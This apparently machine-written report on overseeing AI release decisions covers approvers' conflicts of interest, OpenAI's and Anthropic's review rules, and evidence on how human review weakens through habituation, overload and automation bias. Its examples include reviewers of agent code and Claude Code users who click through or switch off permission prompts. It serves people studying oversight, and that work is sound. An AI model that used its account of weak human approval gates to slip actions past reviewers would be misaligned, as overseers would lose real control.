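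If an approver is recused and has no substitute, the work may go undone, or she may choose her own replacement on the day. A deputy who reports to her is little better, because he knows which answer she wants. The organisation should name a substitute for each approver at the start of the year, before anyone knows which release will need one. If Lang owned shares in the vendor, for instance, the medical director of a partner hospital might replace him, with written authority from the board of Lang's hospital to decide on its behalf.

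### A separate reporting line

Many reviewers own little or no company stock but depend on a boss who wants the system launched. A separate reporting line gives someone else control of their pay, promotion and dismissal. Reviewers are then less close to the engineers, who may share less information with someone from another department. The arrangement also needs a manager senior enough to protect the reviewers.

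A separate reporting line protects a reviewer only up to the point where it meets the product team's line. If the head of product and the head of safety both report to a chief executive who wants to launch, the reviewer is only one management level further from the pressure to approve. Reporting to a board committee gives her more protection, but few directors know enough about a reviewer's daily work to judge it fairly. A practical compromise is to keep the reviewer's daily manager and require the committee's consent before anyone can dismiss, demote or transfer her.

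A dispute at OpenAI shows why dismissal needs special attention. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes their claim that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denies the allegations and says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, which Balesni disputes.

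Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the chilling effect on colleagues that the former employees warned of could occur even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. A reviewer who sees safety staff lose their jobs, and who doesn't believe the official reason, may object less strongly next time. If a committee outside the release chain examined such dismissals first, a company with good reasons could more easily convince its remaining staff.

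### Changed pay

An independent reporting line doesn't help if the reviewer's pay depends on the launch. The simplest change is to remove release dates and sales from the performance targets of anyone who reviews or approves deployments. The company can replace them with goals such as finishing reviews on time or finding faults that others missed.

Equity is harder to change because it is often a large part of an employee's pay. A company can at least ban approvers from selling shares for a fixed period after a release they approved. With a long enough ban, the approver with $4 million of stock would be better off financially if she delayed once the chance of disaster exceeded 6%, rather than 12%. She would still profit from launching when the chance was lower, and a one-year ban would do nothing about harm that took three years to appear.

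These changes can make recruitment more expensive, and new incentives can also distort judgement. If a reviewer earns a bonus for each serious fault, she will call more faults serious. The organisation therefore needs to check whether she was right, for example by having a second person review a random sample of her findings. In many release decisions, no one ever learns whether the reviewer was right, and a fixed salary is then safer than a bonus.

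### Outside review and the Gujarat experiment

Hiring outside reviewers removes the conflicts of interest that come from having a salary, shares and a career at the company. It costs money and takes time, since outsiders have to learn how the system works and the company has to protect its secrets. The main danger is that outsiders want to keep the client. A large field experiment in India suggests how serious this problem can be and how to reduce it.

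Industrial plants in Gujarat had to have outside auditors measure their pollution, and they normally chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year trial in which they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

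Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which honest mistakes would not explain. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

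The old auditors were also outsiders, so formal independence was not enough. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. An organisation that copies only the fixed fee and still lets the launch team choose the reviewer should not expect the same result.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI evaluation than to pollution measurement. A second engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney, but two competent, honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Few organisations can test the most capable models, so random assignment may mean choosing from only three. The plants also faced a regulator that could act on the audits, which probably explains part of the fall in pollution, whereas an AI developer can ignore an evaluator's report unless someone enforces its findings.

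The payment and checking rules are still easy to copy. At the hospital, the board's committee could keep a list of three qualified reviewers, draw one for each major release and pay them an agreed fee from its own budget. It could then ask another reviewer to repeat 30 of the 400 test questions. This would cost much less than a second full review, and the first reviewer would know in advance that someone might check any part of her work.

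OpenAI has begun to write conflict-of-interest rules for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The subjects covered by the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A *cooling-off period* is the time someone must wait before moving from one side of a review to the other. It is one of the few ways to reduce the influence of a hoped-for job on a reviewer, because the delay gives the reviewer less reason to please a future employer.

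### Membership of OpenAI's oversight committee

A board committee can provide something close to outside review if its members have no part in the decisions they examine. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee did not meet that standard when the board formed it in May 2024. The directors who led it were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was also the chief executive, so he was helping to oversee his own management.

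OpenAI reorganised the committee that September and left Altman out. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) calls it an independent board oversight committee and names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. The committee, along with the full board, had authority to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns.

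Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody has left since the earlier announcements, the committee's members are now Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Removing Altman eliminated the most obvious conflict, but management can still influence the committee through the information it supplies.

A less obvious conflict comes from the company's structure. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the for-profit company. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Kolter would sit only on the nonprofit's board, with the right to observe all for-profit board meetings, while the other three members sat on both boards. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the for-profit board. On that count, three of the five members help govern the business whose releases they oversee.

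Critics think the whole arrangement creates conflicts of interest. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* says only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano, do not also sit on the for-profit board. According to the site, OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required the Foundation to add one such director within a year, and Christiano's appointment met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The campaigners consider this the bare minimum.

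Directors who sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards learn about a release early and can raise concerns while executives are making commercial plans. But a director who has just supported a higher sales forecast will find it awkward to delay the model on which the forecast depends. OpenAI has promised that decisions about safety and security will come before financial considerations, as Fortune reported, but this promise doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A simple improvement would be to require that directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board make up a majority of the committee.

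Even then, the Foundation would have an institutional interest, because it holds a significant equity stake in the company and a successful launch can give it more money for its charitable work. This is a better motive than personal gain, but it is still a financial reason to favour a launch.

Neither Christiano nor the Foundation mentioned in their announcements whether he kept any shares or other financial interest from his years as an employee. He may have none, and a one-line declaration would settle the question. His pessimism about AI isn't a conflict of interest. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years. Someone who disagrees may think he will be too strict, but he gains nothing if he is wrong.

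### Anthropic's rules for outsiders and insiders

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, bars outside organisations that review the company's Risk Reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The same rule applies to each person who carries out the review and to everyone above that person in the organisation. None of these people may share a home with anyone at Anthropic or have a family or romantic relationship with them.

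Including reviewers' superiors is a good idea that other organisations often miss. A reviewer who owns no shares is still not independent if her director owns some and edits her report.

Anthropic also wants reviewers with a reason to be candid. For example, it excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. Applied literally, this rule is weak, because a group that gets 90% of its income from AI developers would pass. A numerical limit, such as a third of annual income, would be easier to enforce, though few evaluators might meet it now.

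The ban on financial interests may also be too strict. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and pension funds may soon own some, so a reviewer could acquire a tiny interest without knowing it. The policy sets no minimum amount, so Anthropic will probably have to exempt broad investment funds or lose good reviewers over trivial holdings.

Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic chose who reviewed it and only had to consult the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, the Trust has had to approve the choice. This is a weak form of one part of the Gujarat reform, because the Trust can reject a lenient reviewer but cannot appoint a demanding one whom Anthropic has not proposed.

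Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if either the Trust asks for one or the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that a reader of the public version could not judge the conclusions. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and the company asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually approved the report, so the review is more likely to influence the next decision than to prevent a bad one. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust do theirs.

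The policy protects insiders mainly through its complaints process. Staff can report suspected noncompliance anonymously or by name and choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to protect complainants from retaliation and to update the board every quarter on all reports, whether or not an investigation confirmed them.

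The policy does not require that board member to be independent of management, so a director who is also an executive would qualify, even if he had approved the same release alongside the officer. The policy has no equivalent provision for complaints about the chief executive, the other approver. One may exist in Anthropic's separate policy on noncompliance reports and retaliation, which the company updated in February 2026 to add reporting channels. A complaint about any approver should go to a director who had no part in the decision and doesn't report to anyone who did.

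The conflict-of-interest rules at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly cover people who cannot approve a release. Anthropic bars outside reviewers who hold its shares, but its Responsible Scaling Policy sets no comparable limit on the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI removed its chief executive from the committee that oversees releases but left the go/no-go decision with him or someone he designates. General company policies on conflicts may cover some of the gap, but they usually deal with matters such as contracts and private investments and rarely treat an employee's ordinary shares as a conflict.

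The difference is reasonable because an outsider's review is of little use without independence, whereas a company needs someone with authority to take responsibility for its decisions, and that person will nearly always have a stake in it. Barring a founder from running the company would be absurd, but weaker remedies are available for approvers. Each could declare the size of their shareholding and the next date on which they may sell. If that date fell within, say, 60 days of a major release, the company could require the consent of directors who own no shares. Anthropic already requires the consent of the board and the Trust when its case for a release relies heavily on marginal risk, so adding this second trigger would not need a new structure.

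### A five-person panel

Suppose an AI developer lets a panel of five approve its releases by majority vote, with at least three votes cast. The members are the launch lead, a safety lead who reports to her, the author of the main evaluation, a finance executive and an outside expert under contract. All five have a reason to approve the release, despite their apparently balanced mix of skills. For example, the finance executive's bonus depends on revenue in the quarter of the launch, and the expert's contract ends in two months and can be renewed only by the launch lead's department. If the expert alone voted no, the release would still be approved four to one.

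| Member | Conflict | What the member may advise on | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch lead | Her targets depend on the release | The case for launching, and any questions about the product | No |
| Safety lead | The launch lead decides his pay and appraisal | The remaining risk, in a written recommendation sent straight to the voters | No, unless his reporting line changes for good |
| Author of the main evaluation | She would be judging her own work | The methods, the results and their limits | No |
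| Finance executive | Her bonus depends on this quarter's revenue | The cost of a delay, in figures | No |
| Outside expert | The launch lead's department controls the renewal | Anything | Yes, once the board's committee controls the contract |

The safety lead is the hardest member to exclude because he may understand the risks better than anyone. Moving him to another manager for the week of the vote would not help, since he knows the launch lead will write his next appraisal. If the company moves him permanently to a manager who has no target for the launch, he can vote on later releases.

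The outside expert's conflict is easier to fix. The board's committee should take over her contract, pay for this review in advance and promise that the launch lead will have no say in her later work for the company. Ruling out other paid work from the company for a year would be safer still. If she depends on the company for most of her income, even that may not be enough, and the committee should find someone else.

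After these changes, only one member can vote, which is fewer than the panel's rules require. The company should not lower the minimum to one. An outside expert can judge evidence, but she can't accept the remaining risk for the company or fund safeguards. The company also should not let the finance executive rejoin the vote on the grounds that her conflict seems the mildest, because a conflict rule offers no protection if the company waives it whenever it is inconvenient.

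The company would do better to use a list of substitutes drawn up before anyone knew about this release. It might choose a safety lead from another product and the head of customer support, who has the authority to pay for safeguards and will have to deal with complaints if the model misbehaves. Neither has a target that depends on the launch, and with the expert they make three voters.

Both substitutes will probably own company shares, and banning every shareholder would leave no insider able to vote. When a case would disqualify every judge who could hear it, some courts apply a *rule of necessity* that lets a judge hear it anyway. A company can do the same for ordinary shareholdings, provided the substitutes declare the size of their holdings, agree not to sell for a fixed period after the launch, and step aside if someone with a smaller stake is available. This exception should not cover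 people who work on the launch, because the company can replace them.

The panel can then still use most of the excluded members' knowledge. The four excluded members send their advice in writing three days before the meeting. A colleague who didn't write the main evaluation repeats part of it and sends the results to the voters. The voters write down their provisional views, then question the advisers, and vote after the advisers have left. The record lists the substitutes and the reason each original member did not vote.

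Objections from the four advisers deserve more weight than their support. If the launch lead says her own product isn't ready, she is arguing against her interest, so her warning is more credible than her praise would be. The same is true of the safety lead, who risks annoying his boss by objecting. A written objection from any of the four should therefore send the decision to the board's committee, even though none of them can vote for the release.

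If the company cannot find two suitable substitutes, the whole decision should go to that committee. Its members may need a week to read the papers. Meanwhile, the launch lead could ask for a release to a few customers, with a fixed end date and a way to switch the model off. She should not approve this release herself, because it is still a deployment decision.

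## How repeated requests weaken review

An approver with no conflict of interest can still approve a bad decision, because people tend to check less carefully when requests keep coming. The hospital's nurse may read and send a hundred drafts in a day. If she starts to miss errors, she may be tired, but there are at least four other reasons why a conscientious person stops checking. Her manager will probably call it approval fatigue and offer her more breaks, which would help with tiredness but do little for most of the other causes.

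### Five causes

The nurse may be tired after nine hours of work, which is fatigue in the strict sense. *Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to a request because they have already seen many like it. A habituated nurse clicks through drafts even when she is well rested, because she has already seen five thousand of them.

*Overload* means reviewers get more requests than they can examine properly in the time they have. It becomes more likely as AI systems produce work faster than people can read it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways systems of several AI agents can fail.

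*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. It can affect a nurse's judgment of the first draft they ever read, especially if the software has labelled it safe. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system when they saw its decision before forming their own.

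Review also weakens because real faults are rare, a cause that is easy to overlook because the reviewer has done nothing wrong. If 999 drafts in 1,000 are fine, a nurse who checks them learns, correctly, that the next one almost certainly is too and that careful reading will hardly ever find a fault.

| Cause | What the data would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Missed faults increase with hours worked and decrease after a rest, for every kind of request | Breaks and shorter shifts |
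| Habituation | Missed faults increase with the number of similar requests a person has seen, and remain high the next morning | Fewer repeats, or a change of reviewer |
| Overload | Missed faults increase whenever the queue is long, even early in a shift, and decrease when it shrinks | Fewer requests or more reviewers |
| Automation bias | People miss more faults in an item the machine has recommended than in the same item without a recommendation | Forming a view before seeing the machine's |
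| Rarity of real faults | Missed faults increase as faults become rarer, even for a rested person with few requests | Practice on known faults, with feedback |

Records from an ordinary day rarely show whether fatigue, habituation or overload weakened review. Hours worked and drafts read increase together, so a decline between morning and evening could come from either fatigue or habituation. Records from the next morning help separate these two, because sleep should remove the fatigue but leave most of the habituation. A quiet week helps separate overload from habituation, because overload should disappear while habituation remains.

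### Reviewers of AI-written code

Some of the most direct evidence about AI comes from reviews of code written by AI agents. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an agent proposes a change as a *pull request*. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. They submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

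The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the group with the least experience to 42.4% in the group with the most, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

The 14.5-point difference probably overstates how much a typical reviewer changed, because it compares the two extreme groups. If the groups depend on the raw number of earlier reviews, the latest group contains only the busiest people, who may have been lenient from the start. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. On that measure, approval rose 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. Even the most experienced group approved fewer than half of the requests.

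They also wrote less. The average number of comments attached to particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the earliest and latest groups, and the number of words in them fell by 28%. Yet the median wait for a review after an agent opened a pull request rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That figure includes time in the queue, so it doesn't mean that people read for longer. The researchers suggest that reviewers had larger backlogs or put routine requests from agents last.

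The comparison group was 11,415 reviews of code written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' requests and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, the approval rate for human requests had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' requests was about 10 percentage points higher. The gap was wider in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human code.

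This comparison counts against fatigue and overload as the main explanation, since a tired or overworked reviewer would presumably review everyone's code less strictly. But it uses monthly averages, and only 26 reviewers of agent code had enough data to compare the same person across both periods. Nobody knows why approval of human code fell.

### Whether the reviewers' trust was justified

Yu and colleagues favour habituation over the possibility that the agents earned their higher approval rate. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before, whereas these reviewers commented less. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate hardly changed wrote about as many as before.

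But reviewers mostly comment on problems, so if the code had improved, someone who read every line would also approve more and comment less. Justified trust therefore explains the fall in comments nearly as well as habituation does.

Two other checks support the researchers' case better. The typical size of a pull request stayed about the same, so the agents were not just submitting smaller changes. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by 9 to 10 points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex, which suggests that the reviewers changed, rather than any one product. Still, all the agents received updates during 2025 and could have improved together, and reviewers who also wrote the agents' instructions may have learned to write better ones.

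The researchers also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time. They fitted a statistical model for each reviewer and found that approval was more closely associated with the number of reviews completed than with the date. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the two effects are hard to separate with as few as ten reviews per person.

The study did not record whether approved code later broke, so it cannot show that more faults got through. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. Counting the approved changes that later caused bugs would help, but it would not fully settle whether reviewers had become less attentive, because better code could hide a lapse in attention. A stronger test would be to give experienced and new reviewers the same faulty code and compare how many in each group notice the faults.

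The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that reviewers become more lenient towards AI agents as they gain experience. It gives weaker evidence that they read less carefully, and no evidence of how much harm results.

### Permission requests in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. This was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing it with an automated check on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% and suggests that many users approve requests by reflex.

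Repeated requests may well weaken review, but the nurses' 97% approval rate is poor evidence of it. In the hospital's test, 388 of 400 drafts were acceptable, so a nurse who judged every draft correctly would also approve 97%. A nurse who rejected 12 drafts at random would have the same approval rate but would, on average, catch fewer than one of the 12 bad drafts.

More generally, let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that users catch, and *f* the share of safe requests they reject for other reasons, such as a change of mind. The acceptance rate is

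A = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d(1 − c)

When dangerous requests are rare, the acceptance rate hardly depends on how well users catch them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users reject 2.9% of the safe ones. They would accept 97.0% of all requests if they caught every dangerous one, and 97.1% if they caught none.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task, so they evidently can say no. The requests themselves must account for part of the difference between this rate and the rate for single commands. Someone may reject a plan just because they want a different design, while a single command offers little to disagree with.

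The company also measured missed faults directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisable as dangerous from the text.

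Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like habituation, although tiredness could produce the same decline, and people who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who didn't. Even early in the session, testers did not refuse about 83% of the dangerous commands, so repetition within the session cannot explain most of the failures. Some testers may already have been in the habit of approving requests in their normal work. Others may not have cared much, since the code was not theirs and nothing they valued could break.

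Anthropic was arguing for its new default, and a comparison with inattentive people favours the automated check. In an earlier, more cautious post, the company reported that the check had missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions, and said that replacing careful manual approval with it was "arguably a regression".

Repeated requests can also lead people to remove the approval step. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. The 97% excludes those sessions, so it leaves out some of the least cautious use.

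### Repeated alerts in medicine

Prescribing software has interrupted doctors with warnings for decades, and doctors override most of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for this on records from 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. The first was overload from too much information or too many uninformative alerts, and the second was habituation, which they call desensitization. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

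Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept about 14% with one more reminder per visit. About a quarter of all reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. When the share of these repeats was five percentage points higher, the acceptance rate was 10% lower.

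The number of patients a clinician saw and the number of visits made no measurable difference. Having many reminders on screen was apparently more of a problem than having a busy year, which fits overload better than tiredness. The study did not support habituation either. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. It was a flu vaccine reminder, and acceptance may have fallen because patients seen late in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere.

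Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also could not tell which overrides were mistakes and which were doctors rightly dismissing irrelevant warnings they had already seen.

Accepting a reminder usually creates work for the clinician, whereas approving an AI agent's code usually ends the work. Clinicians who accept reminders less often over time and programmers who approve code more often could therefore both be drifting towards the easier answer. Anyone who compares such studies needs to check which answer took more effort.

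More recent hospital research suggests that timing and relevance affect whether staff pay attention to alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, describes staff who ignored frequent false alarms and sometimes deliberately disabled them, as some programmers do with permission requests.

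### The dispute over decision fatigue

*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making decisions is tiring in itself and makes later decisions worse. The most famous evidence for it is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, for about six minutes each, with two breaks for food. Judges ruled for prisoners about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65%.

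The researchers suggested that a tired judge takes the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for other rulings, and used almost twice as many words. A tired reviewer of an AI system's outputs would presumably drift towards approval instead, because a refusal is the decision that needs explaining.

In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disputed the assumption that the order of cases was effectively random. They interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and officials, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. In their data, those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with one. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

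Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found a less obvious problem. Suppose a judge who never gets tired wants to stop at a certain time and avoids starting a case that looks long. Favourable rulings take longer, so the last cases before a break will mostly be refusals. In his example, with five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all rulings were favourable, the expected share among cases the judge can still start is

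(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

Glöckner's simulated judge produced a decline about as large as the real one. His argument is weakened by its assumption that judges can guess roughly how long the next case will take, since Danziger and his colleagues say that judges did not know its details in advance. Without that guess, the simulated decline appeared only when Glöckner both let successive rulings resemble each other and dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study did.

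The simulation makes the size of the effect hard to believe, although the judges may still have been tired. Glöckner also notes that 23 laboratories, testing 2,142 people for a related kind of mental depletion, found an effect close to zero. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that no psychological mechanism could cause an effect as large as the one reported for the judges. The dispute matters for AI because legal writers cite the hungry judges as a reason to use automated decision aids, a practice that *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) objects to.

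A much stronger test used data from a Swedish telephone service where nurses decide how urgently callers need care. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) had a journal accept their hypotheses and methods before they saw the new data, so they could not pick whichever pattern looked most like fatigue. The data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

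In the early afternoon, nurses finishing the morning shift and nurses starting the afternoon shift took calls from the same queue. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and the second for 0.6 hours. Decision fatigue should have made the first group fall back more often on their usual rating for that type of call, or rate calls as more urgent to be safe, but the differences between the groups were tiny. A comparison of calls before and after breaks showed small differences in the opposite direction. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was decision fatigue.

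In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. This rise is not good evidence of fatigue on its own, because people who call at midnight probably have different problems, and their local clinic is closed. A company that finds more approvals on Friday afternoons should likewise check what its staff submit on Fridays before it blames tired reviewers.

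Andersson and colleagues did not check whether the ratings were correct, so tired nurses could have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average. Most shifts lasted six to eight hours and included breaks, so the result is weak evidence about an engineer who has worked until midnight all week before a launch. Other researchers have reported signs of decision fatigue, such as doctors prescribing more antibiotics later in the day, but most looked for patterns in old records without fixing their methods in advance. Tiredness therefore has the weakest support of the explanations tested here, at least for people working normal hours. A manager whose nurses miss errors should look at the number and kind of requests before changing the shifts.

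### From small approvals to release decisions

Nearly all this evidence concerns decisions that take seconds or minutes. The hospital's medical director approves perhaps two releases a year, which is too few for him to become habituated the way a nurse does to pressing a button. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is modest evidence that people engage more with larger, less frequent requests.

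Reviewers at a large AI developer may read many reports with the same layout and the same conclusion, that the model stays below the danger threshold. Someone who has read twenty of them could easily skim the twenty-first. Automation bias can also affect reviewers when automated test results or an AI-written summary come first in the file. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

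The rarity of faults may be a bigger problem for releases than for small approvals, because a release reviewer may not learn for years, if ever, that she missed one. This gives her little chance to improve, whereas a nurse who misses a wrong dose may hear about it within a day.

A single request can also overload a release reviewer if it comes with hundreds of pages of evidence and a launch date that managers have already announced. OpenAI has faced several reports of this kind of pressure. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that some members of its safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. A team member said the tests had been squeezed into one week, but that this was enough time to complete them. The company said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

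In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its latest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Automation speeds up tests a computer can run, but it does less to shorten the time a person needs to understand an odd result, argue about what it means and think of a further test. A week may be enough to finish the planned tests but leave no time to fix the problems found.

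The release of GPT-6 Astra is a more ambiguous case. OpenAI attacked its own safeguards at the last minute, which could mean that it rushed the review or that it was careful and kept testing until the end. The slowdown in August suggests that OpenAI can move its launch dates.

Deadline pressure differs from the five causes because it can lead a reviewer to approve a fault they have clearly seen, rather than miss it through habituation or overload. The reviewer may decide that the fault isn't worth delaying a launch everyone expects. Boeing's delegated staff blamed heavy workloads and schedules for the undue pressure they reported. They were presumably still reading what they reviewed, so varying the requests or adding breaks would not have helped them.

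These effects will be hard to measure for releases. A rise of 14.5 percentage points is easy to detect in 11,429 code reviews, but in ten releases it amounts to one or two extra approvals, which could easily be chance.

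## Keeping the number of requests within what reviewers can handle

Overload is easier to prevent than habituation or deadline pressure, because an organisation can calculate it in advance. Suppose a group of hospitals now uses the drafting system, and clinics keep asking Maria Duarte, the pharmacist, to approve changes to it, such as a reworded instruction or a new type of question. She has 300 minutes a day for this work and needs about 30 minutes to examine a request properly, so she can handle about 10 requests a day.

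### How delay grows near full capacity

The hospitals should plan for fewer than 10, because requests do not arrive evenly. If only five come in on Monday, Duarte cannot save the spare time for Tuesday, when there may be fifteen. A simple formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time between a request and her decision:

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

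Capacity and arrivals are in requests per day, and the answer is in working days.

| Requests per day | Share of Duarte's time in use | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a day |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |

Going from 8 requests to 9 adds half a day to the delay, and going from 9 to 9.5 adds a whole day. If a manager sees that Duarte is free 10% of the time and fills half of that time with more requests, the delay will double.

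The formula assumes one reviewer, requests that arrive at random at a steady average rate, and review times that vary widely around a mean of 30 minutes (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that nobody withdraws a request and that the queue has had time to settle. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, the mean time at 9.5 requests would be just over one day. If clinics often sent their requests on the same morning, the mean time would be longer than the table shows. At 10 requests or more, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing.

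With 40 requests a day, Duarte could keep up only by spending 7.5 minutes on each, a quarter of the time she needs. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) says that the number of items multiplied by the review time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. He cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

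### Sorting requests by risk

Duarte can handle 40 requests a day if most of them don't need a full review. Suppose 6 of the 40 involve doses, new groups of patients or access to more data, and she reviews those in full. The other 34 go ahead under rules that the medical director approved in advance. She picks a tenth of these at random and spends 15 minutes checking each one. Her average workload is

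6 × 30 + 34 × 0.1 × 15 = 180 + 51 = 231 minutes

This is 77% of her capacity, which leaves some room for busy days.

If the sorting rule is too strict, each request that moves up to full review adds 28.5 minutes on average. Duarte has time for two more, but a third would bring her total to 316.5 minutes, which is more than she has.

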